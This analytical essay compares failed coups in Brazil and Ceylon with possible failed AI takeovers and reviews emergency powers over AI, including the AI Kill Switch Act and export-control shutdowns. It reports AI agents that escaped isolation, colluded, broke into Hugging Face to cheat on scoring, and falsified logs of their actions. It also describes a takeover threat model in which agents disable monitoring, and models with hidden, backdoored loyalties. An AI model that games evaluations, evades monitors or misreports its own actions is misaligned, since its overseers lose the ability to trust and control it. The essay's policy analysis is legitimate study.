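On 8 January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became Brazil's president, supporters of his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, broke into Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court in Brasília. Most of the crowd came from outside the state apparatus, so the riot alone would not count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and several of his former ministers and generals of plotting to keep him in power after he lost the election.

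Lula responded within hours by putting the capital's police and security services under federal control until 31 January. Brazil's constitution requires such a decree to state its scope and duration and to go to Congress within 24 hours, and both chambers approved this one in two days. Lula chose a civilian to run the operation and refused to hand security to the armed forces, some of whose members he suspected of sympathising with the rioters. Federal control ended on the date set in the decree.

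The constitution also prohibits amendments while a federal takeover, a state of defence or a state of siege is in force. A rule like this in Turkey would have forced the government to end the emergency before holding the 2017 referendum.

Critics say the extra power went to a judge instead. On the night of the riot, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court suspended the elected governor of the Federal District, which contains Brasília, for ninety days. He was already in charge of an inquiry into threats against the court and false news about it, which the court's president had opened in 2019 without a request from prosecutors. In that inquiry and related cases, Moraes ordered searches and blocked social media accounts, and in 2024 he suspended the platform X throughout Brazil for more than a month. Prosecutors say the plot included a plan to kill him, so critics describe him as victim,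 investigator and judge in the same affair.

The court replies that its rules allow it to investigate crimes against itself, and that somebody had to act when the prosecutor general would not. The full court upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one in 2020. It confirmed the governor's suspension within days, and Moraes let him return early, in March 2023. In December 2024 the justices voted nine to one against removing Moraes from the case, reasoning that the whole country is the victim of a plot against democracy. If threatening a judge were enough to disqualify him, a defendant could get rid of any judge that way.

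That last argument is strong, and the votes show that Moraes did not act alone. But the wider objection remains that the court was judging an attack on itself, with no higher court to correct it. Justice Luiz Fux, the only member of the five-judge panel who voted to acquit Bolsonaro, argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a former president. The court's inquiry also had no end date, unlike Lula's decree, and was still open more than six years after it began.

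### Ceylon's law against the plotters of 1962

In January 1962 senior police and army officers in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, planned to overthrow the prime minister, Sirimavo Bandaranaike. One of them informed the authorities, and the police arrested the leaders before they could act. The government doubted that it could convict them under existing law, so parliament passed a new law and backdated it to 1 January.

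The law retroactively legalized holding the suspects without trial. It allowed statements to the police that a court would normally have excluded as evidence, and set a minimum sentence of ten years with the loss of all property. It also replaced the jury with three judges chosen by the justice minister. Ceylon's Supreme Court ruled that the minister could not choose the judges, and parliament gave that power to the chief justice. In 1965, after a trial of more than 300 days, the trial court convicted eleven of the defendants.

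The defendants appealed to the Privy Council in London, which was still Ceylon's highest court. It quashed all the convictions in *Liyanage v. The Queen*, decided in December 1965 and reported in 1967. Ceylon's constitution did not expressly reserve judicial power to the courts, but the judges inferred that it did so from the way it protected judges' appointments. They held that Parliament could make general criminal law but could not write a law aimed at particular people to secure their conviction and increase their punishment, because this amounted to deciding their case.

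The law applied only to this plot and would lapse when the trials were over, but the Privy Council did not think that this made it harmless. "What is done once, if it be allowed, may be done again," the judges wrote, and next time the crisis might be smaller. Because of the ruling, men whom a court had found guilty of plotting against an elected government went free.

The limit held because the judges who enforced it sat outside the country, where neither the government nor the plotters could pressure them. Their location also made the limit easy to remove. After Bandaranaike returned to power, her government ended appeals to London, and the 1972 constitution made parliament the source of judicial power. That year, parliament also set up special commissions with looser rules of evidence to try people accused of taking part in a 1971 armed uprising.

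## Emergency powers over AI, in force and proposed

The governments of Brazil and the Philippines responded to attacks that anyone in their capitals could see. A failed AI takeover might be almost invisible from outside, which would make it harder to decide whether an emergency existed and when it had ended.

### What a government would see

No AI takeover attempt has occurred, so any description of one is a guess. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, sketches how an attempt might begin inside an AI company in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Some AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would start running secretly on the company's computers, disable the monitoring meant to find them, and recruit newer and more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would come to control it. They might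 later seize power from governments and armies that depended on the same systems.

If the company's staff found the agents and shut them down in the first weeks, officials would probably learn of it from the company. The public would not have seen the attempt, so it would look more like a secret plot, which Powell and Thyne do not count as a coup attempt. People would have to trust the company and the government about how serious it had been.

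### The break-in at Hugging Face

The nearest event so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat on the test.

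The agents were therefore not trying to take over anything. Cotra still thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She points to the number of agents, how well they cooperated and how far they went to deceive the scoring software. This is one investigator's impression, and nobody can measure the distance to an event that has never happened. The agents also falsified some records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators checked. These false entries were small tests aimed at the scoring software, but officials investigating a real takeover attempt would have to rely on the same kind of records.

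According to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026), the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. That day, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to let the government shut down AI models. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report and was strengthening its security.

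On 29 September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The Los Angeles Times reported that the state of California filed its own suit in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

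*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September. Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that criminal law usually depends on proving what a person intended, which is difficult when a program acted on its own. He suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. One senator from each party worried that limits on American companies would help China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

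Turkey's government declared an emergency five days after the coup attempt, whereas the US Congress had passed no new power to shut down an AI model more than four months after the break-in. The break-in killed nobody and threatened no official's job, so senators could treat it as a problem of security and compensation. A real takeover attempt would probably frighten them much more, even if it failed.

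### Older emergency laws

The main emergency laws in the United States and Britain long predate commercial AI agents, but some could apply to an AI company, its computers or the networks that connect them.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US, 1976) | A national emergency, which the act does not define | The president | One year, renewable without limit | Congress can end it by a law that the president may veto; courts can hear challenges |
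| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad | The president, after declaring a national emergency | As long as that emergency lasts | As above |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | A need of national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | The president, who can delegate to agencies | No general limit on an order, but most of the act expires unless Congress renews it | Courts |
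| Communications Act, section 706 (US, 1934) | For radio, any national emergency; for wired networks, war or the threat of war | The president | For wired networks, until six months after the war or threat at the latest | Courts, including over compensation for owners |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | An event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Ministers, usually acting through the monarch | 30 days, after which ministers can make new regulations | Both houses of Parliament within seven days; courts |

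The National Emergencies Act followed the 1974 Senate inquiry into old emergency laws. The powers available to the president after a declaration come from more than a hundred other laws, and he has to name the powers he intends to use. Newsweek reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech in early December 2026, but only the president can declare one.

Congress originally gave itself the right to end an emergency by a simple majority vote in each house. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use such votes to bypass the president, who has since been able to veto them. President Trump did so in 2019, after both houses voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Ending an emergency that the president wants to keep therefore takes two-thirds of each house, whereas Ackerman's escalator would require ever larger majorities to continue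 one. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. It would be useful against a model that had copied itself onto servers abroad or that a foreign government was using. It would fit poorly if an American company's model misbehaved in an American data centre, because the threat would not have come from abroad.

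The Defense Production Act is better suited to taking over an AI company's resources than to stopping its models. It lets the government have its own orders filled first and direct scarce goods to defence. After a takeover attempt, the government might use the act to claim computing capacity for its own investigators. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the act requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

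Section 706 would let a president close communications facilities or put them under government control. Lawyers disagree about how far the 1934 law covers the internet. Even if it applies, closing a network would cut off hospitals and banks along with the AI system.

Britain's act gives ministers wider powers than any of the American laws, but with much stricter time limits. Emergency regulations can authorise almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including the confiscation or destruction of property, so ministers could probably order a data centre to switch off. They must be satisfied that the measure is necessary, urgent and proportionate, and they may not amend the Human Rights Act or ban strikes. Courts can strike the regulations down. If Parliament is in recess, it must return within days. Regulations lapse if Parliament has not approved them within seven days of ministers submitting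 them, whereas in Turkey decrees stayed in force after parliament missed its deadline. Britain did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how well the limits would work in practice.

### The order that switched off two models

The US government has already caused a company to shut down AI models without using any of these five laws. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, as Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

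The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) conclude that the likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement takes effect at once. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, it had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

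Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible, with one large gap. The law clearly covers a model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, and it is doubtful that this counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

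The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. The department had published no standard, so outsiders could not check whether the model exceeded one.

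The department lifted the order later in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans. The order's short duration counts in the government's favour, but nothing in the letter's likely legal basis required it. On that basis, Commerce would have decided when to end the order, and the 2018 act exempts its decisions from the general law under which courts review federal agencies. An opinion piece, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument available.

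Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the government. In February the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon relied on a procurement law that the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as the Chinese company Huawei. A federal judge found that the designation was probably unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*. The judge had not yet decided the whole case, and Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court in June.

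That ruling does not prove that the June order was retaliation too. Amazon's researchers had found a real flaw, though its seriousness was disputed. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Because the government gave no public reasons for the order, a court could not easily have told whether the motive was security or punishment.

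The government's control over new models kept growing after it lifted the order. On 2 June Trump had asked companies to volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system. The government had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Like the law that gave Chávez control of Venezuela's Supreme Court, the framework did not depend on a declared emergency, so it would not expire when an emergency ended.

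### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal for a shutdown power is the bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, and news reports treated the bill as a response. But the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July. The break-in drew attention to an existing plan, much as coup attempts helped Stevens and Erdoğan get presidencies they had wanted for years. Unlike them, Lieu would not hold the power he proposed, which would go to an administration of the other party.

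The bill would cover a company that offers others an AI system trained with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model, cut off users or shut the model down completely. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

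An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown, and reports to Congress.
3. The company obeys, saves the model's weights and records, and warns its users. Officials then check that it has complied.
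4. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it has to keep obeying. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day. If it barely met the revenue threshold, the fine would be nearly fifteen times the roughly $1.4 million a day it earned from the model.

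The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

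The incident must occur outside structured testing. The second kind sets a high bar, but the last two require no harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told the Senate hearing that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people. If a model knowingly deceived a monitoring system in ordinary use, the secretary could issue an order. In practice, the main limit on the power would be the proportionality requirement, which the secretary would be the first to judge.

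Yet the same definition might not cover the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts red-teaming, but defines it as testing in a controlled environment, which no longer describes agents that are inside another company's computers. However, it also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had a serious argument that the break-in was exempt while the government was trying to act.

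The 15-day reporting deadline is too long for such an event. The agents started exchanging messages on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and most of their activity had stopped by the end of 13 July. A company that took the full 15 days would have told the government after it was over. The secretary could act sooner on other information, but would often use the power after the immediate danger had passed, as Turkey's government did with its emergency decrees.

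An order would also bind only the company. If a model had copied its own weights to a computer elsewhere, which the bill treats as a sign of lost control, the company could not switch off that copy. The government would need another law to make the computer's owner do so.

The bill's largest gap is that it sets no end date for an order and requires no renewal, so a shutdown would last until the secretary lifted it or the court overturned it. The report to Congress has no deadline, and Congress could stop an order only by passing a law. The secretary would also revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could therefore widen the power without a new vote. Turkey's government claimed a similar freedom to rewrite the limits on its own decrees.

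Court review is stronger than it was in Turkey because the bill, unlike Decree 667, does not stop judges from suspending an order while they hear the case. But only the company may use this route to court, so a hospital or software firm that depended on the model would have to find another way to object.

### Other proposals in Congress

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in September with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Because Congress would make the decision in advance, no official would need to declare that something had gone wrong or be tempted to exaggerate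 an incident. The regulator would also control the length of the pause, which would end when its rules were ready.

| | June export-control order | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A security concern, with no published standard | A covered incident outside testing | Development of the prohibited kinds of AI |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Department | Secretary of homeland security | Congress, with a regulator to write the rules |
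| Duration | Until the department lifted it | No end date | Indefinite ban; pause until the rules exist |
| Court review | Very limited | Appeals court in Washington, on the company's request | Depends on the final text and the regulator's rules |
| Position at the end of November 2026 | Lifted in June | In a House committee | Not passed |

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, deals with oversight in normal times. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month. If Congress passed the first version, the states would have less say relative to the federal government in how to respond to AI incidents.

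Companies have also asked for some government control. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein likewise concludes that if the federal government means to switch models on and off, Congress should write the standards and the procedure.

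Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the end of the session. House Democrats elected him to the fourth-highest post in their leadership on 18 November, so he will have more influence in the next Congress if the bill fails in this one.

### The case for preparing a power in advance

The main argument for a shutdown power is the need to act quickly. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response and no agreement on the best warning signs. Governments depend largely on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

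A government without a law for this situation would have to improvise, and would probably use whatever power it could invoke fastest. The June order is an example. A statute could settle in advance who decides and what evidence they need, which would help the company as well as the public. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection and regular exercises. Most of these would improve a response without giving any official the power to shut something down.

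A severe incident might require much more than one company shutting off its AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible measures into three classes. The mildest involve closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next would shut down parts of the internet and deny the AI system computing power. The most extreme would involve turning off electricity and factories, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Powers on this scale would affect everyone, including people who had never used AI.

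Gruetzemacher also argues that a government must not relax containment until it has removed the threat, because a hostile AI system might have left dormant copies on other devices. This is sound engineering advice, but it creates a serious legal problem. Nobody can prove that no copy exists, so an official who wanted to keep emergency powers could always point to the possibility. Turkey's government reasoned the same way about Gülen's network. In both cases, a lack of evidence could mean that the threat is gone or that it is still hidden.

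### The case against trusting whoever holds the switch

In the same month as Conner's article, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that lawmakers had left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill would give the decision to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss, but it leaves the other two questions largely open. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, also noted that the Trump administration would decide.

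A secretary who wanted to punish a developer could use the bill's loose definition of lost control to find an incident in its models and ignore the same behaviour in a competitor's. This could happen under any administration, but this one had already acted twice against a single company, and a judge had found that one of those actions was probably retaliation. The proportionality requirement and the right to go to court would help, but a company could lose its customers in the weeks before a ruling.

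Public fear would make such a power easier to abuse. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. The poll followed a break-in that injured nobody. After a real takeover attempt, legislators and judges would probably be as reluctant to oppose the government as they are after a failed coup.

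Other critics doubt that the power is needed or would work. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the idea of an AI system locking its operators out of their own servers as science fiction. That view is harder to defend after the July break-in, when the agents got into computers that OpenAI had never meant them to reach. TechRound raises the more practical objection that a legal order achieves little once copies of a model are in circulation. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a shutdown order would then stop law-abiding users first.

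These objections are mostly about how the power is designed. The bill already requires a company to preserve a model's weights when it shuts the model down, so the government could let an order expire and still study what went wrong. If each order lapsed after 30 days, as British emergency regulations do, the secretary would have to give fresh reasons to keep a model off, and could impose a new order if a hidden copy appeared. Gruetzemacher recommends a similar approach for accidental failures, with automatic cut-offs that engineers can quickly reset, like the trading halts triggered when share prices fall too fast. He does not think this would be enough against an AI system that was actively resisting. None of the proposals before Congress includes a rule for deciding when such an emergency is over.

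## Who could gain control of AI after a failed AI takeover

If no rule sets when an AI emergency ends, the officials holding emergency powers will decide that themselves, and they could still control AI long after the danger has passed. This is an inference from past coups and from how governments and companies restricted AI during 2026.

### How far the comparison with coups goes

Not every step by which a dictator gains power after a failed coup applies equally well to AI.

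| After a failed coup | Evidence | Inference for a failed AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler learns which colleagues would betray him | Dictators' personal power rises after failed coups, but not after assassination attempts or civil wars | Weak: a rogue AI system would expose few human rivals |
| Frightened colleagues accept his protection | Single cases, such as the soldiers in Sierra Leone who gave up their weapons | Plausible: other companies and legislators would also fear a second attempt |
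| Critics risk sounding like the plotters | Single cases, such as Kenya after 1982 | Plausible: opponents of new controls could seem careless about the danger |
| The ruler makes his gains permanent before the fear fades | Cross-country data for the first two years; Turkey's laws for longer | Plausible, especially if the new controls have no end date |

The comparison with failed coups is weakest on information, because an AI system has no faction in the cabinet for the surviving leader to arrest. Its defeat would therefore probably strengthen the defenders as a failed coup strengthens an elected government, through public support and a general reluctance to oppose them. Only a handful of cases support this part of the argument.

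If people had helped the AI system, investigators would look for collaborators. Many engineers and users might have helped unknowingly, by running its code or passing on its messages. A frightened government might treat contact with a rogue AI system as proof of guilt, as Turkish courts did with the use of the messaging app ByLock.

### Which checks the shock could weaken

No single person controls advanced AI today, partly because several companies compete to build it. A government that distrusts one developer can buy from another, and competitors have the skills to test each other's claims. But these companies build their models by similar methods, so if one company's model tried to take over, officials would have good reason to suspect the others and might allow only one or two trusted companies to continue.

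Open-weight models limit anyone's control over AI, because anyone can download them and no company or government can cut off their users. If the rogue system were an open-weight model, or had spread by copying itself, the case for banning such models would be very strong. But a ban would also remove the main alternative for people the approved companies refused to serve.

Employees can refuse an order or tell the public about it. After a takeover attempt, a company would want fewer people to have access to its models and records, and might treat an employee who gave documents to a journalist as a security threat.

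Judges already find it hard to review decisions about AI when the government keeps its reasons secret, as it did with the June order against Anthropic. Evidence about a takeover attempt might include methods that would help someone repeat it, so officials would have a better reason for secrecy than they had in June. A judge who could not examine the evidence would probably defer to the government.

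Foreign governments can press for information and build their own models, but few can build advanced ones. The June order targeted foreign users, including those in allied countries, which suggests that a frightened American government would restrict them early. China's developers would remain outside American control.

### Who would get the credit

After the failed coup in Indonesia in 1965, the general who defeated it gained power at the president's expense, so it matters who would get the credit for stopping an AI system.

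The developer's staff would probably discover a failed takeover first, and they would hold most of the evidence, but they would also have built the AI. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company that stopped a competitor's model would get the credit without the blame. Even an embarrassed industry can argue that people need its products for protection. In an open letter that August, AI companies and other signatories predicted more attacks using AI but stressed that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses.

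A security agency could gain authority without much public credit. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), it is the only federal agency able to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Most of its work is secret, so few outsiders could judge whether it had exaggerated the danger.

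A president could gain power after a failed takeover without having helped to stop it. He could announce the victory on television, and most American emergency powers already belong to him. But he would depend on the agency and the company to explain what had happened, and he could replace the head of the agency more easily than the engineers who understood the models. He might therefore hold the legal authority while the company kept much of the practical control. Both would benefit from staying on good terms, which would make them less likely to restrain each other.

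### Four routes to lasting control

Governments and companies are already discussing or using several measures that would put AI in fewer hands, and a takeover attempt would strengthen the case for all of them.

One candidate is a single state-run project. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that a commission of the US Congress has called for an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Centralising development could end the race between companies, leave more money for safety, and make it harder for foreign spies, or the AI systems themselves, to copy a model's weights. But no outside team would have the skill to check the project's work, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. After an AI system had nearly escaped, legislators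 would probably grasp the security argument much more easily than the danger of relying on one supplier.

Licences could have a similar effect if only a few companies could meet the conditions. The number of leading developers may shrink even without licences. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, only three companies had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The report cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A developer that must satisfy unpublished standards has a strong reason not to criticise the officials who apply them.

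A third route is to limit the most dangerous abilities to a small approved group. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gives defenders a head start over criminals. Forethought is concerned that such limits may not apply to the people at the top. A chief executive could demand unrestricted access in order to work faster, and a head of state could demand it for national security.

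Finally, governments could monitor computing power and its users. A hidden copy of an AI system needs a computer to run on, so searching for one would mean watching data centres and their customers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), suggests investing in technologies such as chips that report where and how people use them. Records detailed enough to reveal a rogue model could also reveal what journalists and opposition parties were asking their AI systems. Monitoring would probably be the hardest of the four measures to end, because nobody could prove that the last copy was gone.

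### The restrictions on cryptography research

In a dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, officials limited who could work with a dangerous AI ability. The government and the companies had a serious reason to keep the results from spreading, though no AI system had tried to seize control.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described attacks that its models had helped find on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. These attacks did not affect systems in use, but later findings did. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and consulted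 the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat. But VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

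The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all three had, and the joint statement did not mention a pause.

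The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. The Reuters report, as summarised by Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, describes three proposals:

- people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need government security clearances
- commercial users would be less able to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings

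Under such a rule, the executive branch would decide who could work on the subject. Foreign citizens generally cannot get an American clearance, and judges have rarely questioned refusals since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. The first look would also give an advantage to an agency that both breaks and protects codes, since it could exploit a weakness before anyone else knew about it. In this case, though, the NSA publicly urged organisations to replace the vulnerable encryption, which would reduce its own ability to exploit the weakness.

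Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that companies and independent experts opposed controls on research, saying they would harm national security. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If researchers elsewhere can find the same weaknesses, a pause in the United States gives them time to catch up. This objection is strongest against a long pause, but a delay of a few months could still help if people used it to replace the old encryption.

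Forethought's advice on hacking abilities supports part of what the NSA and the companies did. Forethought recommends giving such abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, with several independent groups watching how they use them, because a single holder would pose a very high risk. At least two companies and an agency knew of the findings, so no one person had a monopoly on them. But the reported proposals mention no role for Congress or the courts and no end date.

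An end date for the secrecy would be fairly easy to set. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. There will be less reason for secrecy as others follow, although messages already intercepted and stored will remain at risk.

The US government has given up control over cryptography before. Until 1996 it regulated exports of strong encryption software as if they were weapons, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining limits. By then, foreigners could easily get such software elsewhere. If code-breaking AI spreads in a similar way, the new restrictions might fail too.

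### Why control over AI could outlast a ruler

Suharto governed Indonesia for three decades but resigned in 1998 after mass protests, when many of his ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet. Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy running. Forethought argues that AI could remove this dependence by doing their work.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of people who work for them, but a developer could train an entire AI workforce to obey one person. A head of state could argue that, as commander-in-chief, he should have the final say over military AI, and the government could deploy it hastily because of rivalry with another country. Forethought also expects less scrutiny in a crisis, when leaders might use emergency powers to deploy AI with minimal oversight.

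AI could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a successor that appeared to serve its users while secretly working for him. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next. If armies and ministries later adopted these systems, he could control those institutions without holding any office. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a signal appears, though such deception was still basic and easy to detect when Forethought wrote its report.

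The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI abilities that help someone seize power, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. A leader with sole use of them would have more help with planning than all his opponents combined. He could also use them to insert hidden loyalties into AI systems that nobody else had the skill to find.

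In the earlier worked example, the elites needed a two-thirds chance of success before they would resist. If AI soldiers cut that chance to 5 per cent, the elites would resist only if the gain from winning were more than 19 times the loss from failing. The ruler's advantage would also not fade as it does after a failed coup, because AI soldiers would not later refuse his orders. Forethought suggests that leaders could use AI to preserve their goals far into the future, so even a ruler's death might not end his control.

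Forethought's argument requires AI that surpasses top human experts, and the first two risk factors also require armies and governments to have handed much of their work to AI. The discovery of weaknesses in the internet's cryptography is evidence that AI is approaching the necessary skill in one relevant field, but not that generals are ready to replace their troops with AI.

A failed AI takeover might make officers less willing to give AI systems weapons, because they would have just seen one turn on its operators. Forethought considers people less likely to use obviously untrustworthy AI in a coup. But governments might also conclude that they need AI to stop the next attempt because people are too slow.

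Officials who had just fought an AI system that ignored its instructions would want AI that obeyed, which could create the risk of a coup that Forethought describes. Forethought's main safeguard against a coup is AI that refuses unlawful orders, even from a president. The officials might see such a refusal as the same fault, and the easiest fix would be a model that always obeyed the person in charge.

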